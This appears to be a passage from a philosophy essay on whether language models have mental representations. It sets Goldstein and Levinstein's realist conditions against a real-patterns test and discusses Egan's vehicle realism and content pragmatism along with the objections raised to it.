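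Goldstein and Levinstein examined five conditions that realists have placed on mental representation and concluded that there is strong evidence that language models meet them. The table compares each condition with the nearest part of the real-patterns test.

| Realist condition | Some of the evidence | Nearest part of the real-patterns test |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | A probe reads the Othello board with an error rate of 1.7 percent | Decodability |
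| These states cause behavior | Editing the decoded board changes the predicted moves | Causal use |
| They support reasoning of a familiar kind | GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop much as people do, by how it is built and used | Predictive payoff over many questions |
| Their structure mirrors the world | GPT-3, after examples of north and east only, could also identify south and west | Generalization |
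| A selection process produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce errors | None |

Realists and deflationists could often agree that a model represents something, though for different reasons. Most in both camps will be satisfied by a direction that a simple probe can read, that carries over to new cases, and whose removal changes the answers it should. The realists' condition about a system's history is the only one with no counterpart in the deflationist view, and every trained network meets it. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

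Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about belief and desire. A model's answers can change a great deal with the wording of a prompt, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing a stable goal. Programs that use models to write software carry out long plans, but their users set the goals, and each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that some of their conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet a few of them to some extent. They think realists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs and desires, because researchers have complete access to a model's insides and comparatively limited evidence from its behavior. But an interpretationist who counts the activations as data has the same advantage.

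### Egan's real vehicles and useful contents

Frances Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical states that carry contents, and a pragmatist about the contents themselves. Her simplest example is an adding machine. One mapping identifies the physical states that matter to how the machine works, and another assigns them numbers under which the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. The states and their causal roles are as real as genes. We justify the assignment of contents by how well it helps us explain what the machine can do.

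A scientist interested in the frog's place in the food chain may say that its state represents a fly, while one who studies how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks that both are right for their purposes, because the frog's nature doesn't settle which content to assign and the scientist's question does. She calls the content a *gloss*, an informal commentary on the theory. The theory itself describes the mechanism and what its states normally correlate with, which is enough to explain the frog's success. In Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the gloss also explains errors, since a mechanism's runs count as accurate or mistaken only under a gloss. The deflationist who has to find a standard of error could use this account.

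In the bird example, Egan's theory would include the direction in the activations, the fact that its value rises when a passage is about a bird, and the fact that raising it makes "feathers" more likely. "The model represents birds" would be the gloss. A follower of Dennett sees no need for this division, because the pattern is as real as any other if mentioning birds shortens the description of what the direction does. The two views differ more over the chess program's belief about its queen, because a scientist using Egan's method would first need a state inside the program to interpret, and no single state corresponds to that belief. Egan says her view isn't the usual kind of interpretationism, since her vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

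Egan is closer to Dennett about everyday talk of beliefs. According to Orlandi, Egan compares it to measuring temperature. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees locates a property on a scale without making the property a number, and "she believes it is raining" likewise locates a causal state without making it a sentence. Orlandi finds the comparison helpful but incomplete, because it is unclear what would count as choosing a different scale for beliefs.

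Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't combine realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. To identify vehicles, neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something, such as the start of a sound, and provisionally take the signals to represent it. Then they revise both the content and the vehicle, perhaps deciding that the timing of a cell's signals matters rather than their rate, or that a whole population of cells is involved. If scientists need contents to find the vehicles, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to call the vehicles real and the contents mere commentary. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism about both or realism about both.

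Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that scientists correlate the signals with a feature of the world, not with a content. The correlation is part of the theory, and it limits which contents are reasonable without fixing one. A provisional content may help a scientist discover a vehicle, but that doesn't make it an essential property of the vehicle. She also wants theories to hold in environments where the original gloss would make no sense. Shea reports in the replies on *Representation in Cognitive Science* that she has made a similar objection to his realism, charging that it contains an unrecognized pragmatic element and leaves contents with nothing to explain.

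Egan's distinction between how scientists find a vehicle and what the vehicle is seems right. The bird researcher used the label "bird" to find her direction, but once she has found it, she can describe its effects on later layers without mentioning birds. Mace and Roskies have a stronger point about which vehicles there are. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, so contents can't bias the search, but two autoencoders trained on the same data can still divide the activations differently. Nobody disputes the individual activations and weights, but how we group them into vehicles depends partly on what we want to explain. A follower of Dennett can accept this more easily than Egan can, since the real-patterns view counts a direction and the concept it carries as real because both make the network easier to describe and predict.
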